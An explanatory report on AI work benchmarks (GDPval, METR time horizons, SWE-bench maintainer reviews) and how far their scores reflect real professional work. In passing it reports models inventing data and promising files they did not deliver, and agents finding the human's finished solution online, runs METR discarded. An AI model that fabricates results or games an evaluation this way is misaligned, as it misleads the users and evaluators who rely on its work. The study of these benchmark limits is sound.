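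### From 12.5% to 84.9%

The published scores rose quickly:

| Published | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 39.0% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The GPT-4o and GPT-5 figures come from the paper's cost analysis, which defines them as wins alone, but they probably include ties. If GPT-5 had won 39% of comparisons outright, it could have tied at most about 8% and still finished behind Claude. That seems low, because graders later gave GPT-5.2 ties in 21% of comparisons.

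Fortune (2025) reported GPT-5.2's score when OpenAI released the model. Brand and Burnham split that score into 50% wins and 21% ties, and GPT-5.2 Pro's into 60% wins and 14% ties. Pro was therefore three points ahead on wins and ties combined, but ten points ahead on wins alone. If ties counted as half a win, GPT-5.2 would have scored about 61% and Pro about 67%.

The ICLR poster also gives roughly 74% for the top model. According to its summary, the newest models "match or exceed" the quality of experts' work, but the abstract of the peer-reviewed *GDPval* paper (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the more cautious 2025 wording, "approaching industry experts".

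The April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which also lists GPT-5.4 at 83.0%, GPT-5.5 Pro at 82.3%, GPT-5.4 Pro at 82.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. The order of the leading models is uncertain. If the test still had 1,980 comparisons per model and all were independent, GPT-5.5's score would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. But nine comparisons of the same task are not independent, and treating each task as a single observation gives a margin of almost five points. All the models above 80% are within that margin of GPT-5.5's score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is not.

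### Where the models did well and what they got wrong

In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. Graders liked Claude's formatting and layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks also come from different occupations than the other tasks, so file type alone may not explain the difference.

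The strongest models nearly matched the experts in government, retail and wholesale, but in some other sectors every model did poorly. Success was highest on tasks that take people less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The Remote Labor Index showed no such decline, possibly because its longest projects involve different kinds of work from its short ones.

GDPval sorted the graders' written reasons into categories to find out why models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised files they did not deliver, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

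Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work in a sample of the comparisons it lost. Most often, they rated the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Examples of catastrophic work include a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud and an insult to a customer. In 23% of cases, the new experts disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's version was better.

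GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the sample was typical, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and about 2% were catastrophic. A professional who hired an assistant with that record would have to check everything, because one piece of work in fifty could do serious harm. But roughly four out of five deliverables were usable, twice the win-or-tie rate.

Some faults were easy to fix. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. The group wrote a longer prompt that told the model to convert its files to images, look at them and correct what it found. The agent then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the rate of glaring PowerPoint errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt did not refer to any particular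 task, so the original scores had understated what GPT-5 could do.

### Why "100 times faster" shrinks

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that the best models completed GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. In the same announcement, OpenAI said these figures covered only the model's running time and the price of using it, and left out human oversight, further attempts and the work of fitting the result into a workplace. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the effect of having someone check the result.

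In their model, a professional gives the task to an AI and reviews the deliverable. If it is good enough, the work is finished. If not, the professional does the whole task by hand:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, w is the probability that the professional accepts the result, and H is the time the professional needs to do the task alone. The group used each model's win rate for w. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals, so M was about 4.5 minutes.

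At GPT-5's rate of 39%, the calculation is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speed-up of 1.12, so the professional saves about 44 minutes on a task of almost seven hours. With GPT-5.2 Pro's rate of 74%, and the same model and review times, the result is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.26 × 404 ≈ 219 minutes

The speed-up is now 1.85. Even a model whose work was always acceptable would reach only about 3.6, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes reviewing it. Below an acceptance rate of about 28%, using the AI takes longer than doing the work without it. GPT-4o, with an acceptance rate of 12.5%, would have made the work about 15% slower.

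The cost savings were similar. On average, a professional's work on a task cost $361, a review cost $86, and GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. With review and repairs included, GPT-5 reduced the cost of the tasks by a factor of 1.18.

The group also estimated a speed-up of 1.39 for GPT-5 when a professional keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is acceptable. The calculation assumes that every attempt at every task has a 39% chance of success, which is the model's average acceptance rate. But if a model succeeds 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average is also 39%, and the professional will never get an acceptable result on the second half. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the calculation underestimates the speed-up, since a professional can improve the prompt after each failure and will get faster at reviewing. The paper has no data to show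 whether this underestimate is larger than the overestimate from using an average rate.

The single-attempt calculation overstates the time saved because it multiplies an average failure rate by an average task length, and models failed more often on long tasks. As a hypothetical example, suppose one task takes 60 minutes and another 748, which gives the same average of 404. If the professional accepts the AI's work 60% of the time on the short task and 18% of the time on the long one, the average acceptance rate is still 39%. But the expected time is now 432 minutes per task, so using the AI takes longer than doing the work without it.

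Other assumptions make the formula too pessimistic. A professional would often repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and might accept work a little worse than their own. If the professional had accepted the roughly 82% of GPT-5 deliverables that were usable, the speed-up would have been about 2.2. The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking human work.

The review time of 109 minutes comes from graders who compared several deliverables for a task they had not seen before. Someone who already knows the task might need less time. But a professional who, unlike the graders, has no expert's version to compare with the AI's draft may take longer to notice what is missing. The formula also assigns no cost to a catastrophic mistake that gets past the review, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

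### A complete brief and a single attempt

In GDPval, the model receives everything it needs to know about the assignment at the start. Patwardhan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since working out what the task is often takes effort in real work. They also excluded tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal information, a company's own software or communication with other people.

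The graders judged 89% of the tasks to be well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. This suggests the written requests are realistic, but it doesn't show how often professionals receive such requests or how many conversations come before them.

To test how much the detail in the prompts mattered, the group shortened them to 42% of their original length on average. They no longer told the model where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled especially to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its scores are not comparable with the main results. It changed only the prompts, so the model still had the right files and no irrelevant ones to sort through.

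The research company SemiAnalysis made a similar criticism in November 2026, when it released GDPx, a test that requires the model to find its own context. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, SemiAnalysis considered GDPval impressive for its time but outdated now that agents can search large collections of files.

As in the Remote Labor Index, the model gets no feedback on its first draft. OpenAI's example of work this leaves out is a lawyer revising a brief after a client's comments.

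Some tasks have become easier with time. More than half of the public tasks require web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of them are set at a date that has since passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. They also found two tasks whose web sources were no longer accessible. These problems affect too few tasks to explain the rise from 47.6% to 84.9%.

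### Graders who disagree

Two graders who judged the same comparison agreed 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measured agreement as one minus the difference between the two graders' scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Two graders who gave random verdicts, with 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses, would reach 52% on this measure. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so it was probably below 70.8% for the strongest ones.

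With 1,980 comparisons per model, differences of opinion between graders largely average out, and a model that scores 85% has almost certainly produced better work than one that scores 48%. But random grading errors also pull scores towards the middle. If every comparison had one correct answer and each grader found it with the same probability, agreement of 71% would mean that graders are right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better than the human's would then score only about 82%, because graders would wrongly choose the human's work in the remaining cases.

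Real grading is more complicated, since ties count as successes and some disagreements reflect taste. Still, the calculation suggests that scores in the eighties may be close to the highest the test can measure. In February 2026, when the top score was 74%, Brand and Burnham had already described GDPval as the closest to saturation of the three benchmarks they reviewed.

Graders may also reward work for looking good. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI has not described what it did to make experts judge like a paying customer and look beyond superficial features. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025 largely because of its formatting and layout, even though GPT-5 was more accurate. A prompt that mainly improved GPT-5's formatting added five points to its win rate. It is unclear how much of the effect of appearance on scores is a flaw in the test, since a client would also reject a slide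 with text running off the edge. Graders had to justify their choices and spent over an hour on each comparison, which gave them time to check the content, but the study did not measure how often they missed errors in good-looking work.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to predict which deliverable an expert would prefer. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. If chance agreement is 52%, the grader's improvement over chance was about three quarters of the experts'. It agreed with experts less on deliverables from OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that AI models tend to prefer their own output.

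OpenAI left out 12 of the 220 tasks because its automated grader could not assess them reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python code, and was poor at judging sounds other than speech. OpenAI offers it to other researchers as an experimental service and does not use it in place of human experts.

### A company that tests its own models

OpenAI designed GDPval, recruited the graders and publishes most of the results, including those of its competitors. It had an interest in the outcome, but its first paper ranked an Anthropic model highest. OpenAI also ran Claude through Anthropic's website so that the model could use a new feature for creating files. Outsiders can inspect the 220 tasks that are public.

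The problems lie more in what OpenAI chooses to test and train on. Brand and Burnham noted in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GPT-5.2 in an outside version of the test and might have scored above 74% in OpenAI's, so the highest published score may not belong to the best model. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval score would improve, and it did. A company can improve its results on its own test without copying any answers, for example by training on many similar office documents. This might make the model better at office work in general or mainly at the kind of work in GDPval, and readers can't tell which from a GDPval score.

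### Versions graded by AI, and GDPval v2

The outside version that Brand and Burnham mentioned is GDPval-AA, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It uses only the 220 public tasks and runs every model in the same scaffold. As of February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared deliverables from two models at a time, and Artificial Analysis turned the results into Elo scores. The comparisons include no human work, so they can show that one model is better than another but not whether either does as well as a professional. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge for freelance projects had a similar limitation.

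OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) listed scores from a second edition, GDPval-AA v2, but not win-or-tie rates against human experts. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748, Claude Opus 4.8 1,600, GPT-5.5 1,494 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 962. On the usual Elo scale, the first two are almost even, and GPT-5.6 Sol would beat GPT-5.5 in about 81% of comparisons.

These scores can't be converted into win-or-tie rates. GPT-5.5's lead of about 530 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro implies odds of roughly 21 to one in a direct comparison. Three months earlier, human experts had judged the two models' work as good as or better than professionals' work 84.9% and 67.3% of the time, which implies odds of less than three to one between them. Disagreement among human judges, which narrows the gaps between scores, may explain part of the difference. The AI judge may also give weight to features that human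 experts consider minor, and the two tests ran the models in different set-ups.

GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, is a separate test with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design projects. IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while generating 22% fewer output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures are only differences between OpenAI's models, so they do not show how close any of the models came to a professional.

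## METR's analysis of messy tasks

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval use tasks that professionals did for clients or modelled on their own jobs. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, comes from tasks that a program can score. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The forecast applies to real jobs only if progress on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones.

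METR's 170 tasks ranged from picking the right file, which takes a few seconds, to machine-learning projects that take a person eight hours or more. None required the agent to work with other people or agents. Few required it to ration a limited resource or penalized a single mistake, and the environment rarely changed unless the agent changed it. METR therefore tried to measure how much the lack of these complications mattered.

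### Sixteen factors

Kwa and colleagues drew up a list of 16 factors that they expected to make real tasks harder than theirs and to affect how well agents do. These are eight of them:

| Factor | When a task has it |
|---|---|
| Limited resource | The agent can use up something important, such as a fixed number of queries to a checker |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weak worker in the field could easily make an early mistake that permanently lowers the score |
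| Dynamic environment | The situation changes even if the agent does nothing |
| Difficult counterfactuals | The agent can't easily tell whether it caused an effect, for example when a computer system sometimes slows down by itself |
| Implicit requirements | A result can meet the written conditions and still be useless, like a small language model that needs a minute to write one word |
| No ready-made check | The agent has to do real work to find out whether its answer is right |
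| Information seeking | The agent must discover something it could not have known beforehand |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint is a major source of the difficulty |

The other factors include a real-life source, scoring that is unclear or not fully automatic, opponents that exploit weak play, and real-time coordination. The garden-centre report would have at least four factors, because it came from a real client, had no ready-made check, and depended on facts the analyst had to find out and on wishes nobody had written down.

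Two contractors and one researcher labelled whether each factor was present in each task. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16. Every factor counts equally, so requiring an agent to improve its own abilities adds the same one point as lacking a ready-made check. The paper does not report how often the three raters agreed.

The tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. This analysis excluded tasks that take less than a minute. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even their messiest task was less messy than this common kind of professional work.

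### What each factor cost

Agents do worse on longer tasks, so METR first predicted each task's success rate from its length, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. Each additional messiness factor lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a task with two factors would succeed about 28% of the time on an equally long task with six. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

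The effect of messiness can be roughly converted into extra task length. In METR's follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope for these tasks means that the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the length doubles. When the chance of success is near 50%, each doubling lowers it by about 15 percentage points, so one extra messiness factor lowers the success rate about as much as making the task 45% longer. A research paper with nine messiness factors has almost six more than METR's average task, which would be like making it eight or nine times longer. This is only a rough estimate because it extends the trend beyond the messiest task in the data.

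Messiness that makes a task harder for people doesn't necessarily make it harder for AI. In a separate experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents. They replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones, and no longer told the agent which report held the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without those words, it searched more widely. The group ran about a hundred attempts in total, and if half were on each version, the difference could be due to chance.

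### Did models improve more slowly on messy tasks?

Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Models did worse on the messier half throughout, but there was no sign that progress on it was much slower or had stopped.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* pointed out that no model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. It argued that this should have been the headline result, since METR's authors had linked messiness to hard real-world work. The figure is useful evidence against the idea that agents could already do half of all real tasks of a given length. But messier tasks also tended to take longer, which explains part of the low score, and the figure covers only models from spring 2025 or earlier.

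The comparison over time gives success rates for the two halves but not separate time horizons, so it can't show whether both horizons doubled at the same speed. Kwa and colleagues also chose the messiness factors partly because they seemed to cause trouble for the models of the time. They acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the effect of messiness and that the adjustment may work less well for much older or newer models. Few short tasks had high messiness scores, which makes the effects of length and messiness hard to separate.

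### A constant or a growing penalty

Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours on clean tasks, and the horizon doubles every four months. If messy tasks are as hard for it as clean ones eight times as long, its horizon on messy tasks is half an hour. A constant penalty delays progress on messy tasks by a fixed time:

delay = doubling time × log₂(penalty factor)

Eight is three doublings, so the delay is 12 months. But if the horizon on messy tasks doubles only every eight months, the penalty grows and the delay gets longer each year:

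| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 4 hours | 32 hours | 256 hours |
| Messy tasks, constant penalty | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 32 hours |
| Messy tasks, growing penalty | 30 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes | 4 hours |

With a growing penalty, messy tasks are 64 times behind after two years, and a forecast based on clean tasks would be badly wrong.

Kwa and colleagues did a similar calculation with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

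The equal 40-point gains are evidence for a constant penalty, but only for fairly tidy tasks. The penalty might instead grow, because companies can train models by letting them attempt tasks many times and rewarding success. This is easiest when a program can score the result, so models may improve fastest on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. In its follow-up, METR expected all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, but did not know whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress.

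### Are longer tasks harder?

The time horizon metric depends on success rates falling as tasks get longer. They do fall on METR's own tasks, where the time humans take explained about 80% of the variation in success rates. METR's follow-up found an even stronger relationship on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Success plausibly falls because longer tasks of this kind have more steps, and so more chances to fail.

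METR found almost no relationship between the length of a video and how accurately models answer questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If accuracy kept falling at that rate, it would drop below 50% only for videos longer than about 16 hours. A question about a long video may require no more steps than one about a short video, and people can skip to the relevant part.

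Coding also has an exception in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of freelance software jobs from Upwork, where o1's success did not depend significantly on the price of the job. Price should be a reasonable substitute for working time, and one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that he still did not know the reason for the result.

On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer, so the Center for AI Safety chose not to calculate time horizons and kept reporting the automation rate. The lack of a decline is uncertain because the models had few successes in July 2026. GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects, which would average three per group if projects were split into five groups by length. Inaccurate reports of working hours would also make a real decline look flatter.

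*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary office tasks, used much more data. Its tasks came from O*NET, the US database that GDPval also used, and were limited to those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. More than 40 models produced answers. Workers estimated how long tasks from their own occupations would take a person and rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A score of 7 or more meant that the answer was at least minimally sufficient without edits.

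In more than 17,000 ratings, 60% of answers met this standard. The predicted rate fell from 60% to 52% for a task ten times as long, but it would have fallen to about 17% if it had declined as steeply as in METR's tasks. The decline was statistically significant in only about a quarter of job families, and even the steepest was less than half as steep as METR's.

METR's follow-up treats the time horizon as meaningless for a benchmark if, for most models, the odds of failure rise by a factor of less than 1.28 when the task length doubles. In the combined ratings, the factor is about 1.10. When failure depends so little on task length, a small improvement in success rate produces a large change in the horizon. If a model's success rate at its 50% horizon rises to 55%, the horizon grows by about a quarter with METR's slope, but more than quadruples with the slope in the workers' ratings. This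 is why Mertens and colleagues could estimate that the length of tasks that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, while the failure rate took 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve.

The real decline may be steeper than the ratings show. The workers' time estimates are rough, and raters can more easily miss a serious fault in an answer to a task that would take a person a week. The results also combine strong models with small, old ones, although the slope was almost the same for models released before and after the start of 2025. Mertens and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the study covers only tasks that models can at least partly do with text.

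GDPval's results fall between these and METR's, since its win rate did decline with task length. Time horizons therefore make sense mainly for software tasks of a similar kind, where a longer task usually means more steps.

### What METR says time horizons leave out

METR has since explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour workday. METR's test tasks are "much 'cleaner'" than real paid work, which usually involves other people and results that no program can score. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

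The horizon also compares AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity with a project matters, using a few problems in METR's own code. On the four problems that both contractors and the code's maintainers tried, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and AI agents failed it in about 30 attempts. The agents' success rates roughly matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were well below those predicted from the maintainers' times. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore fail at something an experienced employee does in ten minutes.

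Task length also does little to predict which tasks a model will fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a January 2026 note, METR adds that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. METR cannot measure horizons at 99% reliability because that would take about 300 very different tasks at each length.

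METR's suite has few long tasks, even for estimating the 50% horizon. By March 2026, it had about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The estimates therefore depend heavily on what kinds of tasks happen to be common at a particular length, including how messy they are. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. None of the tasks involve a conversation with a person, so a horizon of several years would not have a clear meaning. METR asks whether an AI with such a horizon could complete a long project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone.

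### Rating the tasks again in 2026

METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, but this did not settle the question of messiness. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* (2026), a later post on the forum LessWrong, used new ratings of METR's tasks to look for features that make them easier for AI than their length would suggest. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score, undo mistakes or rely on known methods. The post then compared the ratings with the results of four models: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

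Only one task feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, had a significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant and appeared on only one of three measures. The author still believes that AI is much better at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that the data and method were too weak to show it. All the tasks are software-related and automatically scored, the ratings were yes or no, and the author checked only a few of the ratings by hand.

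In the 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues used human raters and added 16 factors into one score, which can reveal a pattern even if each factor's effect is too small to detect. The 2026 analysis instead tested features one by one, with a strict correction for the number of tests. Its null result weakens the idea that any single feature explains where agents fail, but does not settle whether newer models still do worse on messier tasks overall. Testing that properly would require tasks as messy as writing a research paper, which METR's 2025 suite did not contain.

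## Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

One of METR's messiness factors was scoring that can't be fully automated. Software is a good field for measuring how much this matters, because researchers can run code through automated tests and then show the same code to the project's maintainers.

### How tests score a patch

Open-source projects keep their code in a public repository, and anyone can propose a change. Developers call the change a patch and the proposal a pull request. The project's maintainers read the pull request, often ask for corrections, and then merge it into the main code or reject it.

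SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from merged pull requests. Epoch AI explains that two sets of hidden tests score the agent's patch. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and must now pass, which shows that the patch solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and must still pass, which shows that the patch broke nothing the tests cover. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a later benchmark with tasks from more complex software, follows the same rule.

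Maintainers want a patch to reuse the project's existing functions and follow its naming and formatting rules, because other people will have to read and change the code for years. They also expect it to include tests and documentation and to leave unrelated files alone. The hidden tests in SWE-bench check almost none of these things.

### Eighteen issues and no patch ready to merge

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two kinds of judgement on 18 issues (reported bugs or requested features). Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The same issues had taken experienced developers between 20 minutes and four hours in METR's randomized trial, with an average of 1.3 hours.

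METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold. The agent could not see the tests the human author had written. In several runs it found the human's finished pull request on the web, and METR discarded those runs. In the rest, the agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time (95% interval 19% to 57%).

METR then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of these by hand, four of which had passed the tests. The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault and counted a patch as mergeable only if it had none. All 15 patches had at least one.

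| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect core function | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests separated working code from broken code, but patches that passed had the other faults about as often as patches that failed. The 25% in the last column is only one patch.

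In one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece of text without splitting characters such as emoji, some of which consist of several codes. The project's author had written 26 tests for it, and METR judged the agent's function correct. However, the agent wrote its own code for counting characters when the library already had a function for this, added unnecessary checks, and supplied too few tests and too little documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the patch.

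METR's staff estimated that repairing the patches would take an average of 42 minutes across all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. Both are well below the 1.3 hours that the issues had taken people, so the agent seems to have saved time, though the estimates exclude the time needed to instruct it. The staff made the estimates with the human's finished version at hand and describe them as very rough. In the trial that supplied the issues, developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools.

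The study is too small to show how often test-passing code is mergeable. Even if half of all such patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16. METR did not review any human-written patches in the same way, so it is unclear how many would have avoided all five faults. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and an agent's patches might do better in a less demanding project.

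### What maintainers accepted

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Two maintainers were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts for the individual models add up to 265 test-passing patches, and the other 31 appear to be failed patches used for a separate check.

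The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient on the AI patches than a real one would be.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them and rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected patches were close to acceptable. Decisions on borderline patches therefore depend partly on personal judgement, and one maintainer can reject an AI patch that another would accept.

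To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. Maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with almost 70% of the human patches.

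Some rejected patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests even though they broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the problem. GPT-5's patches had much lower code quality than those from Anthropic's models.

Test scores can also rise while acceptance barely changes. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Opus 4. They rejected many of its additional working patches because of their quality.

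METR also converted both kinds of result into time horizons, using SWE-bench's own estimates of how long each issue takes a person:

| Model | Issues where the patch passed the tests | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
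| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about six times as long when measured by whether its code passes the tests as when measured by whether maintainers would merge it. For GPT-5, it is about 20 times as long. The exact ratios are unreliable because SWE-bench issues vary little in length and METR had to extend the fitted curves beyond the data. METR is confident only that test scores greatly overstate the horizon.

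The study leaves open whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is constant or growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

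### Strict reviewers and first drafts

After the adjustment, the gap between the share of patches that passed the tests and the share that maintainers would merge was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference may come from the projects' standards or from how strict those two people are.

The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 15 points at 54% and about 29 points at 80%.

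The maintainers may also have recognized some human patches, because the code was already in their projects, or spotted AI patches by their style. Reviewing several patches for the same issue could have made them harsher or more lenient over time, but METR looked for this effect and found none.

A larger problem is that the agents had only one attempt, while the human patches were final versions, and most developers revise their work after a maintainer's comments. An agent told to "use the existing function" can produce a second version within minutes, and that version might be acceptable. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects that better prompting could resolve many of the faults. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the acceptance rates do not describe the models of late 2026.

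### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two common causes. A test may require details such as a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message, or it may check for behaviour that neither the instructions nor the existing code mentions. For example, an issue might ask for an error message when a user enters an impossible date. If the test looks for "invalid date" and the agent writes "this date does not exist", the patch fails even though it solves the problem.

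METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. METR had not chosen these patches at random, but correcting for an error rate of this size barely changed its main result.

OpenAI found many more bad tests in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every issue correctly could score as much as 16 points below 100%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed in some way.

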